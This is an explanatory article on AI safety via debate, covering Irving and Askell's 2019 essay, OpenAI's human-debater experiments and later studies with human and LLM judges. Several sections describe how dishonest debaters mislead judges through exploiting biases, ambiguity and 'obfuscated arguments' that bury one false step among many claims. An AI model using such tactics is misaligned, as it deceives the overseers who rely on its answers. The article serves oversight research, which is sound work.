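# The human judge in AI safety via debate: Irving and Askell's "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists"

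## Why does AI safety via debate depend on the human judge?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for answers to a question, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the method at OpenAI. In February 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), an essay in the online journal Distill, argued that debate works only if people judge well enough, and that only experiments on people can show whether they do. The same day, OpenAI announced in a post also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that it was hiring social scientists to run these experiments.

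Debate is one of a family of methods, called scalable oversight, that aim to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't check themselves. Irving, who later moved to Google DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of scalable oversight in their plans for controlling superhuman systems (Reed, 2026).

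### Training on human answers

Irving and Askell start from the premise that nobody can write human values down as simple rules. By values they mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, which are hard to separate from facts. For example, a system can't follow a rule that mentions gender unless it can recognise gender, and Buolamwini and Gebru had found commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. People can still judge which of two actions or outcomes is better in a particular case. So researchers ask them many such questions, train a model to predict the answers, and train the AI system to do what the model rates highly. "Better" covers both facts and values, so "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain" are both good things for a system to say. By 2019 this method had worked on Atari games and simple robotics tasks.

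A system trained on human judgments learns to do whatever those judgments reward. If people approve of claims that sound right but are wrong, it will learn to make such claims. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the system may have no notion of truth apart from what people call best.

Irving and Askell give four reasons to expect wrong answers from people. First, people are biased, and their direct answers mostly reflect fast, heuristic judgment that slow deliberation might have corrected. Second, they lack knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice depends on both medicine and law, and some questions draw on more fields than any one person knows. Third, people have limited capacity to reason through a problem, so nobody can design the best transit system for a city in a few minutes. Fourth, the correct answer may depend on the community. In the trust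 game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. The correct move in one community may be to return at least half, while another community may have a different answer. Asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return could reveal this, but asking how much most trustees *do* return would not.

In all these cases, Irving and Askell think a right answer still exists, and that it is the one a person would give in reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the state in which a person has adjusted their principles and particular judgments to each other until they feel no inclination to revise either. For AI, that means the answer someone would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Irving and Askell are not sure the idea is well defined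 for real people, but debate is an attempt to approximate it with an ordinary judge and a short transcript.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question *q*.
2. They state their answers, *a*₀ and *a*₁, which may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads all of this and picks the debater who gave the most true, useful information.
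5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The debaters learn by playing against each other, as AI systems have learned Go. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and answer without a debate. Neither debater has to lie, because both can defend the same answer. But the reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so the method needs a further assumption to connect winning with truth. In the 2018 paper, the assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and Askell hypothesize that optimal play, in which each debater gives the argument most convincing to a human, results in true, useful answers.

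"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" gives the example of a personal assistant that helps people choose a holiday. The user, who is also the judge, asks where to go. One debater, Red, says Alaska, and the other, Blue, says Bali. If the judge could reliably rank the two places, the debate could end there. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer, until Red points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Now Alaska looks right. Blue replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has no further reply, so Blue wins and the answer is Bali. The judge's opinion changed twice, which shows why the debate has to run until one side has no useful reply left, rather than stop when the judge first feels sure.

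This debate left out most of what matters in choosing a holiday. Red could have objected that Bali is too hot. Blue would have answered that this judge prefers too hot to too cold, Red that Alaska is warm in summer, and Blue that it is January, so Red would still have lost. Each such exchange is one path through a tree of all possible debates. The full reason why Bali is the right answer is the whole tree, which is much too big to show to anyone. But Red was trying to win and could choose any objection. If Red is good at predicting how each path would end, it chose passports because no other objection would have done better. The failure of the passport objection is therefore evidence that objections about heat, cost and jet lag would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, yet a single game between strong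 players is evidence about which move was best. It also follows that a debater may not switch between paths. If Red drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, Red should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

The inference weakens if the debaters predict badly, because they will then miss important arguments. Irving and Askell hope that misleading the judge would still be a losing strategy if the two sides are reasonably well matched. The inference depends more fundamentally on the judge, because at every branch Red is predicting how this particular judge will react. If the judge would fall for some bad objection to Bali, and no reply from Blue could change their mind, a strong Red will use it. The path the debate takes is then evidence of the judge's weakness and doesn't show whether Bali is a good choice for a holiday.

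### An amplifier that works in both directions

The optimistic case for debate is that people can check reasoning they could never have come up with, by testing whether it is consistent with itself and with facts they can look up. If a judge can check facts but doesn't know where to look, an honest debater can tell them. An honest debater can also point out a judge's bias, which helps if the judge is willing to adjust.

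Irving and colleagues give a mathematical version of debate. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a million, which no judge could count during a debate. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds the dispute is over a single number, which the judge tests for primality. More generally, the judge is a fast algorithm *H* and the question is *q*. A single adviser can only look for an argument *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept, which covers the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. A debate asks whether there is an opening *x*₀ such that for every reply *x*₁ there is an answer *x*₂, and so on, until *H* accepts. Irving and colleagues show that, with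 enough rounds, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question. They call this only an analogy, and it is weakest where *H* stands in for the human judge. A mathematician can choose an *H* that suits the problem and makes no mistakes in the final step, but human judges can't be chosen to fit the problem in this way, and they can make mistakes.

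Debates could also become more biased than the judge was at the start, because a judge who is happy to hear their prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. A judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and then refuse to listen to the explanation of why it misleads. Irving and Askell write that the best debater for such a judge "might be quite malicious". The worry about confirmation bias has some support outside debate. In *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), people who researched an AI model's answers online grew more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

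In the one experiment in the 2018 paper, which used a small image classifier in place of a human judge, debate removed most of the judge's scattered mistakes but left predictable ones that a liar could exploit. Given six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. The judge's mistakes had been somewhat scattered on random pixels, but under debate they fell mainly on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only nonblack pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the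 empty space where an 8 would have a stroke.

Irving and Askell suggest that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. They call this "only intuition" and name two ways it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large, leaving no sharp threshold. Or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them. The second possibility seems more troublesome in practice, because if a judge did well on one set of test questions, we could trust that judge on those questions and perhaps no others.

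A debate that fails to settle a question need not be dangerous. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They consider honest ignorance acceptable, but fear a successful lie. Irving and Askell likewise count on inaction usually being available as a fallback, since an AI system that recognises a question as unsettled can wait or hand it back to people.

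Whether human judges are above the threshold was unknown in 2019, and researchers still treat it as a question for experiments. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), credits the threshold idea to Irving and Askell and calls for human experiments to test whether judges are above it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues including Irving, lists sufficiently reliable human input among its assumptions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the results so far as "mixed". In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges.

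### Superjudges

If ordinary people turn out to be below the threshold, it may be possible to find or train better judges, a hope Irving and Askell draw from research on forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Participants estimated probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Each year the team moved its top performers into elite groups of "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, whereas forecasters who had only been lucky would have been expected to slip back towards the average. The researchers concluded that superforecasters are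 "partly discovered and partly created".

The "created" part matters for debate because it suggests that training could help. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters to a training module that took less than an hour. The training improved their accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group across four years of tournaments. Its content probably matters a good deal, since Chang and colleagues' review of earlier work found that simply telling people about their biases is the cheapest approach and the least effective.

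Irving and Askell write that, in the best case, a similar programme would yield "superjudges", with whom optimal debate could be trusted to produce aligned behaviour. But forecasters can be scored once events settle a question, such as whether a missile test happens. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so researchers would have to begin with questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, as in Irving and Askell's proposed human-only experiments. Judges also face a difficulty that forecasters don't, because a debater in training adapts to the judge's blind spots.

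Irving and Askell break the problem into seven questions for social scientists:

1. How well does a person picked at random, with no training, judge debates?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without already knowing the right answers?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one domain to another?
4. Can training make people better judges, and which kind works best?
5. Which questions, and which ways of phrasing them, do people answer most reliably?
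6. Would restrictions on debaters, such as a calm and factual style, make debates easier to judge?
7. Do teams judge better than individuals, and how should they combine their views?

Transfer between domains is probably the most important of these, because people would eventually use debate on questions where nobody can check the verdict. Irving and Askell think there is some chance that skill at judging debates will transfer, even though expertise often doesn't, because evaluating an argument is a different skill from knowing a subject.

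Psychologists had partial answers to a few of the other questions, mostly from work on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues had collected some of this work in 2018. Stanovich and West could partly predict who was prone to belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness, which could help in selecting judges. Goel and Vartanian found that strong negative emotions went with less belief bias, which complicates the case for keeping debates calm. Studies of time pressure had conflicting results.

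Using a team of judges also involves a threshold. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote between two answers is more accurate than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If 101 judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The theorem also requires independent votes, and judges who share a bias will tend to make the same errors when they have all read the same transcript from a debater trained to exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda, which credits Irving and Askell as the inspiration, still lists pooling ratings, weighting them by confidence, and having raters discuss them as open problems.

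## How did they propose to test judges without AI?

In 2019 no AI system could hold a debate in natural language, so researchers had tried debate only on toy tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. But the human problems that worried Irving and Askell might appear only when people discuss realistic, value-laden questions in ordinary language. Rather than wait for better AI, they proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person pretends to be a machine, except that here everyone would know the debaters were human. Such an experiment involves no machine learning, so a psychologist could run it, and researchers could later apply the lessons to debates between AI systems.

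### Is the winning strategy honest?

Each experiment was meant to answer the question "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" A task here means the questions being debated and any information the debaters and the judge receive.

The experiments would need debaters who are good at winning. Suppose pairs of novices debate, with one of each pair lying, and the judges pick the honest debater 80 times out of 100. That only shows how well the judges cope with the lies that novices think of. Some other lie might fool most of the judges, and an AI system that plays millions of debates to win has a good chance of finding it. So before measuring the judges, experimenters would have to train the debaters, let them practise against each other and keep those who win most often. Even then, there might be a better lie that nobody had found. And if the experimenters changed the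 task, they might have to find or train debaters again.

### Choosing what to debate

Irving and Askell's nine criteria for a good task serve four purposes.

| Purpose | Criterion | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring success | Experimenters know the true answer | Otherwise nobody can tell whether the judge was right |
| | There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Researchers want to compare many versions of debate, and each comparison needs a large sample |
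| Testing the judge | The false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the true one | Otherwise honesty wins however bad the judge is |
| | Debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise it is enough to ask the judge directly |
| | A full proof is longer than the debate allows | A debater who can write out a proof can ignore the opponent |
| Making the test fair | The judge can check some facts | Nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that only the debaters saw |
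| | Debaters have no "tells" | A human liar may hesitate or look away, and an AI system would not |
| Matching real use | The task involves known biases (optional) | Debate might reduce a judge's racial or gender bias, or amplify it |
| | The task is realistic (ideally) | People would eventually use debate for science, mathematics and ethics |

Several of these conflict. If experimenters are certain of the true answer, the question is often so easy that no lie about it is plausible. Experts know more than the judge, but they are scarce, so it is hard to collect enough data. In a 2018 talk on the same proposal, Askell added that debates about probabilities are important to study but hard for people to judge.

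Choosing between gambles is a promising task that fails on one criterion. Psychologists have studied people's biases about gambles for decades, and experimenters can calculate the better choice. For example, a gamble with a 40% chance of paying $1 and a 60% chance of paying $3 pays $2.20 on average, which is more than a certain $2. But the honest debater can write out that calculation in one line, so the liar has little chance of winning and the debate doesn't test the judge.

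Tests of social bias have the opposite difficulty, since there may be no agreed answer. Irving and Askell's example is a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names. They found that the name changed the chance of a reply. A debate version could test whether judges stop discriminating once a debater points out that an argument depends on the name. Researchers could measure whether debate helps without knowing which applicants the employers should have called, because most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name.

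Irving and Askell propose running many experiments that each meet some of the criteria, starting with artificial tasks and moving towards realistic ones. This takes longer, and it could miss problems that arise only when conditions combine, such as when a biased judge faces an expert liar.

### A cat, a dog and one pixel

For their artificial task, they used a game that Irving and colleagues had put on a website in 2018. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge sees a blank screen. One debater argues for the true animal and the other lies. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to point to parts of the photograph. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only information in the debate that can't be false.

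One pixel can be enough because each lie has to fit with the rest of the picture. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so there would be green there too. Bob then has to invent something about those pixels. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left, and then Alice reveals that pixel.

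In informal games at OpenAI, the honest debater usually won. The game meets most of the criteria and has an endless supply of questions, but it is quite unrealistic, has no obvious connection to bias, and lets the judge easily draw out signs of lying. For example, a judge can ask each debater to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for someone who is inventing a photograph rather than describing a real one. OpenAI's players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. An AI debater might have no trouble lying quickly, so the honest debaters' success may not carry over to AI debates. Irving and Askell were also wary of running a full study without help from professional experiment designers.

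### Experts before a layperson

In a more realistic test, two experts debate a question from their own field in front of a judge who knows nothing about it. The experts agree on the answer beforehand, and one of them lies. The field could also be non-academic, such as football or local customs.

Irving and Askell tried this with theoretical computer science. One debate was about whether PP and BPP are probably equal. Both are classes of problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, but they differ in how reliable the answers must be. To reduce tells, the debaters wrote a complete transcript with very little input from the one layperson present, then showed it to several others. Even the layperson in the room misunderstood the question and decided that the liar was honest. The misunderstanding was easy to correct, but the honest debater never learned of it.

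In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates has an input that makes its output true. Red, the liar, said a quantum algorithm could do this in about *N*² steps for a circuit with *N* inputs. Blue said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, though not from a page about the question itself. Everything else they said could be false.

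After several tangents, Blue got Red to describe one step of the algorithm. Each possible state of a quantum computer has a number called an amplitude, and squaring its size gives the probability of that state. Red said the step moves a small amount from one amplitude to another. Blue then quoted Wikipedia to show that the probabilities must add up to 1, and Red's step would break this rule. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both amplitudes 0.7, and the probabilities then add up to only 0.98. Red answered that the algorithm corrects the amplitudes after each step, and Blue replied that the laws of physics must hold before the correction too. The debate then reached its limit. All the judges, including those who only read the transcript, picked Blue.

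Irving and Askell included the transcript as an illustration, not as data. They had held only a few informal debates among people at OpenAI, and the question about quantum computers had no proven answer. The later judges read a transcript shaped by the first judge's questions, so anything the first judge had picked up from the debaters' faces could have influenced them too. The PP and quantum debates also differed in subject, so nobody can tell whether the judge's questions made the difference. In the 2018 talk, Askell said that debate seemed to move people towards the truth, but that there was too little data to be certain.

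### How much could such experiments show?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell are optimistic largely because researchers are free to intervene. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in everyday life. AI researchers only need judges who are good enough, so they can train people and drop those who still judge badly, provided this doesn't make the remaining group unrepresentative in some harmful way. They can also drop the kinds of questions that people judge badly and train the AI system to admit that it can't answer them. And they may only need to show that one format is reliably better than another, rather than that a format finds the truth 90% of the time. Irving and Askell think such relative results are more likely to hold for future AI systems.

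Their main worry is that an experiment will suggest that debate works when it doesn't. Human debaters may lie badly because they dislike lying or haven't practised, and most experts have spent their careers trying to explain things correctly. An AI system trained to win may not have these weaknesses, so honesty could win in the experiment only because the human liar was weak. A negative result is easier to trust, because if a mediocre human liar can win, a better one probably could too. Irving and Askell argue that a negative result would also be useful, because researchers could switch to another method while there was time, or press for policies that slow dangerous development.

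Negative results can still mislead. The honest debater in the PP debate lost because of a misunderstanding that a more perceptive debater might have noticed. Relative results also seem less reliable than Irving and Askell suggest, because the format that does best against amateurs could have a weakness that only a skilled liar would find. No experiment with human debaters can remove this doubt. But human judges will be much the same when the debaters are machines, which is the best reason to expect some of the lessons to still apply.

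### The experiments at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team, which included Irving, tried the idea in the second half of 2019. The team began with something like a conventional psychology study. Debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers would read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team would then compare the crowdworkers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and people who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

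The crowdworkers rushed, but debates were also unreliable with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team dropped the statistical comparisons and set a higher standard: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They would fix each problem they found and, once a format seemed to work, try hard to break it.

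Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) In free-text debates, dishonest debaters often dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or drew attention away from the weak part of their argument. So the team made debaters split each argument into two to four short claims. The opponent objected to a claim, the next round covered only that objection, and this continued until the judge had only one narrow dispute to settle.

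Dishonest debaters then began to win through ambiguity, because a 250-character argument has no room for careful definitions. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water in the tub spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true. Explaining the ambiguity took more words than the judge had time for and did not work reliably.

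The team's remedy was cross-examination. An AI debater is a program, so researchers can save a copy of it when it makes a statement. Later in the debate, the opponent can ask that copy what it meant. The copy was saved before the current step came under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that step. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater challenges the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater challenges the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues report that, in the mathematical version of debate, cross-examination extends what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

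The team couldn't copy human debaters, so they devised substitutes. In one, if a debater gives an answer the opponent didn't expect, the two go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there. In another, which the team had not yet tested, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room, returns to read the debate only as far as the disputed statement, and answers the same question.

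The team also started to select judges with a short screening test, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (December 2020). The team accepted people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which gave them judges who could follow an argument but did not already know the answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

Obfuscated arguments remained a problem that neither cross-examination nor better judges could fix. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer in which only a few steps are false, and neither debater can tell which.

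Barnes and Christiano describe how to make one. To defend a false claim *F*, a dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true and argues (1) that *A* is true and (2) that *A* implies *F*. One of these must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The dishonest debater then defends each in the same way, using a new statement, so there are now four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which half to challenge each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. In the debate about counting primes, by contrast, the opponent could always say which half of the range had the wrong count, because the mathematical version of debate assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

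Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because it would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but could not find the false step in the argument.

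Telling judges to distrust long arguments would not help, because honest arguments can be just as long. When the team mapped honest arguments about their physics questions, they had about 30 claims before they were halfway through, and a mistake in any one of many claims could have ruined the conclusion. Correct and flawed long arguments look almost the same to the judge, because in both cases one debater says the argument is sound and the other says it has a mistake somewhere but can't say where. The experiments were meant to test human judges, but this failure comes mainly from what the debaters don't know.

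It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Barnes told the AI safety podcast host Filan (2021) that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work. The team had constructed some obfuscated arguments and judged by eye that people could get good at making them, but Barnes did not think this should convince everyone else. Researchers have still taken the problem seriously. Buhl and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists them among the unsolved problems of debate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) give rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, but their proof depends on stability assumptions.

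### How many social scientists?

Barnes and Christiano thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably be a better next step than more experiments on people. This lends some support to an objection Vael Gates raised on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022). Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, thought many readers had taken the title "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" as a call for social scientists of every kind, but the jobs the paper led to were for people with roughly a PhD in quantitative cognitive science who could program, run large experiments and work with machine learning researchers. Gates guessed that zero to two such jobs opened each year.

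Irving and Askell had encouraged the broad reading. OpenAI's announcement listed economics, political science, neuroscience and law among the relevant fields. In the essay, Irving and Askell guessed that aligning a very advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people to answer questions and judge debates, with many researchers to organise them. But they were describing a later stage, and most of those people would be judges.

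The criticism Gates liked most was that the post confused the number of jobs with the number of researchers the problem needs. In the comments, one reader thought the field should absorb perhaps 5,000 social scientists over 30 years, and another, who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government, had found sociologists "massively useful". But both had mostly policy and governance in mind, so their comments are weak evidence that testing debate judges needs more than a few specialists.

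## Does debate help people find the right answer?

OpenAI's team had dropped its plan for a statistical comparison, so researchers at New York University produced the first solid figures. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of which are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People can answer questions about short stories without debate, but such questions meet several of Irving and Askell's criteria for a good task.

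### Debates about a story the judge could skim

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the full story to choose between two answers. They were given either the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both sides' quotations and arguments.

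Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations added, and 68–72% with both quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Of 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

These writers never answered each other, so nobody pointed out a lie. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges picked the right answer about 75% of the time without arguments, 73% with arguments, and 72% with arguments and rebuttals. Differences this small could easily be chance, and with so few judges the study could have missed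 a modest benefit.

Both experiments compared debate with a strong baseline. Judges who saw no arguments could still search the story and read quotations from both sides, and they answered correctly about 75% of the time.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which software marked as genuine. This setup, called information asymmetry, stands in for a future in which AI systems know things their supervisors don't.

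Nineteen people, twelve of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, with a small points penalty for continuing. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser had as much space per round as the two debaters combined.

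Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancy mistakes, the judge never got the decisive passage out of the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team began the consultancies about four months after the debates and the set of debaters changed over that time.

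When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no detectable difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. A single adviser looks safe when it can't lie well, and Irving and Askell worried about this kind of false reassurance.

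The human judges differed a great deal in accuracy. The two best were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. These scores don't establish that any of them are superjudges, because the researchers identified the best judges by their scores in the same debates, and the top scorers in any group have usually had some luck. If the two judged 18 debates each, a judge with an 84% chance of being right in each debate would get all 18 right about 4% of the time. With 19 judges, one such record would not be very surprising. Two are harder to explain by luck, so some of the difference is probably real, but only new debates could show how much.

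### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept the hidden story but used AI debaters and made them more persuasive. In the strongest version, a model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model, which couldn't see the story, picked the one a judge would probably find most convincing. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

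Khan and colleagues also tested whether persuasion favours the truth. They gave debaters Elo ratings, as in chess, with separate ratings for arguing right and wrong answers. If *E*_C is the rating of the debater with the correct answer and *E*_I the rating of the opponent with the incorrect one, the probability that the judge picks the correct answer is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_I − *E*_C)/400)).

When the two debaters have equal ratings, the judge is right half the time. When the correct side has a 200-point advantage, the judge is right about 76% of the time. Making both debaters more persuasive therefore helps only if the honest one gains more. In these debates, the honest side's advantage grew with the debaters' overall rating, and so did judge accuracy. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because a judge who hears only one side has no opposing argument to weigh against a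 more convincing lie.

This trend appeared with AI judges, though. The human judges read only debates between the most persuasive models, so it is unclear whether people would also have done worse with weaker debaters.

### Why the early results disagree

Information asymmetry probably explains most of the disagreement. A judge who can't see the story starts near 50%, so a few genuine quotations can help a lot. The setup also restricts the dishonest debater, who can quote selectively but can't make up a passage. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Later work with AI judges fits this explanation. According to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when debaters had no material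 hidden from judges, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer directly.

The results also depend on what debate is compared with. Parrish and colleagues compared it with giving the judge no arguments, while the later studies compared it with consultancy, where the judge hears one side. Some of the advantage over consultancy may come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, includes a "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads a consultant for each answer but the two never reply to each other. On easy questions the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with ordinary consultancy. On hard questions the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Rebuttal seems to have added little on the easy questions and perhaps a few percentage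 points on the hard ones.

Debate length is a less convincing explanation, because Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Still, the null results did come from short debates, and in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round, before the other debater could respond to a lie.

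Letting human judges question the debaters did not help either. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy when judges read a finished transcript. This is surprising, given the misunderstanding that decided OpenAI's debate about PP and BPP. A short story may leave less room for such a misunderstanding than theoretical computer science does.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject that people have strong beliefs about, unlike an unfamiliar science fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges gave an answer, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and answered again.

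Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was about 5 points higher, which could be chance (*p* = 0.2). The difference between these two gaps was not significant either (*p* = 0.13), so the results don't show that debate works better for people with mainstream views. The two groups were also about equally accurate at the start, so a person's general view of COVID-19 was a poor guide to how they would judge a particular claim.

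*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 507 participants across five conditions. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. They chose an answer, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no special access to a source text, and participants could not look anything up.

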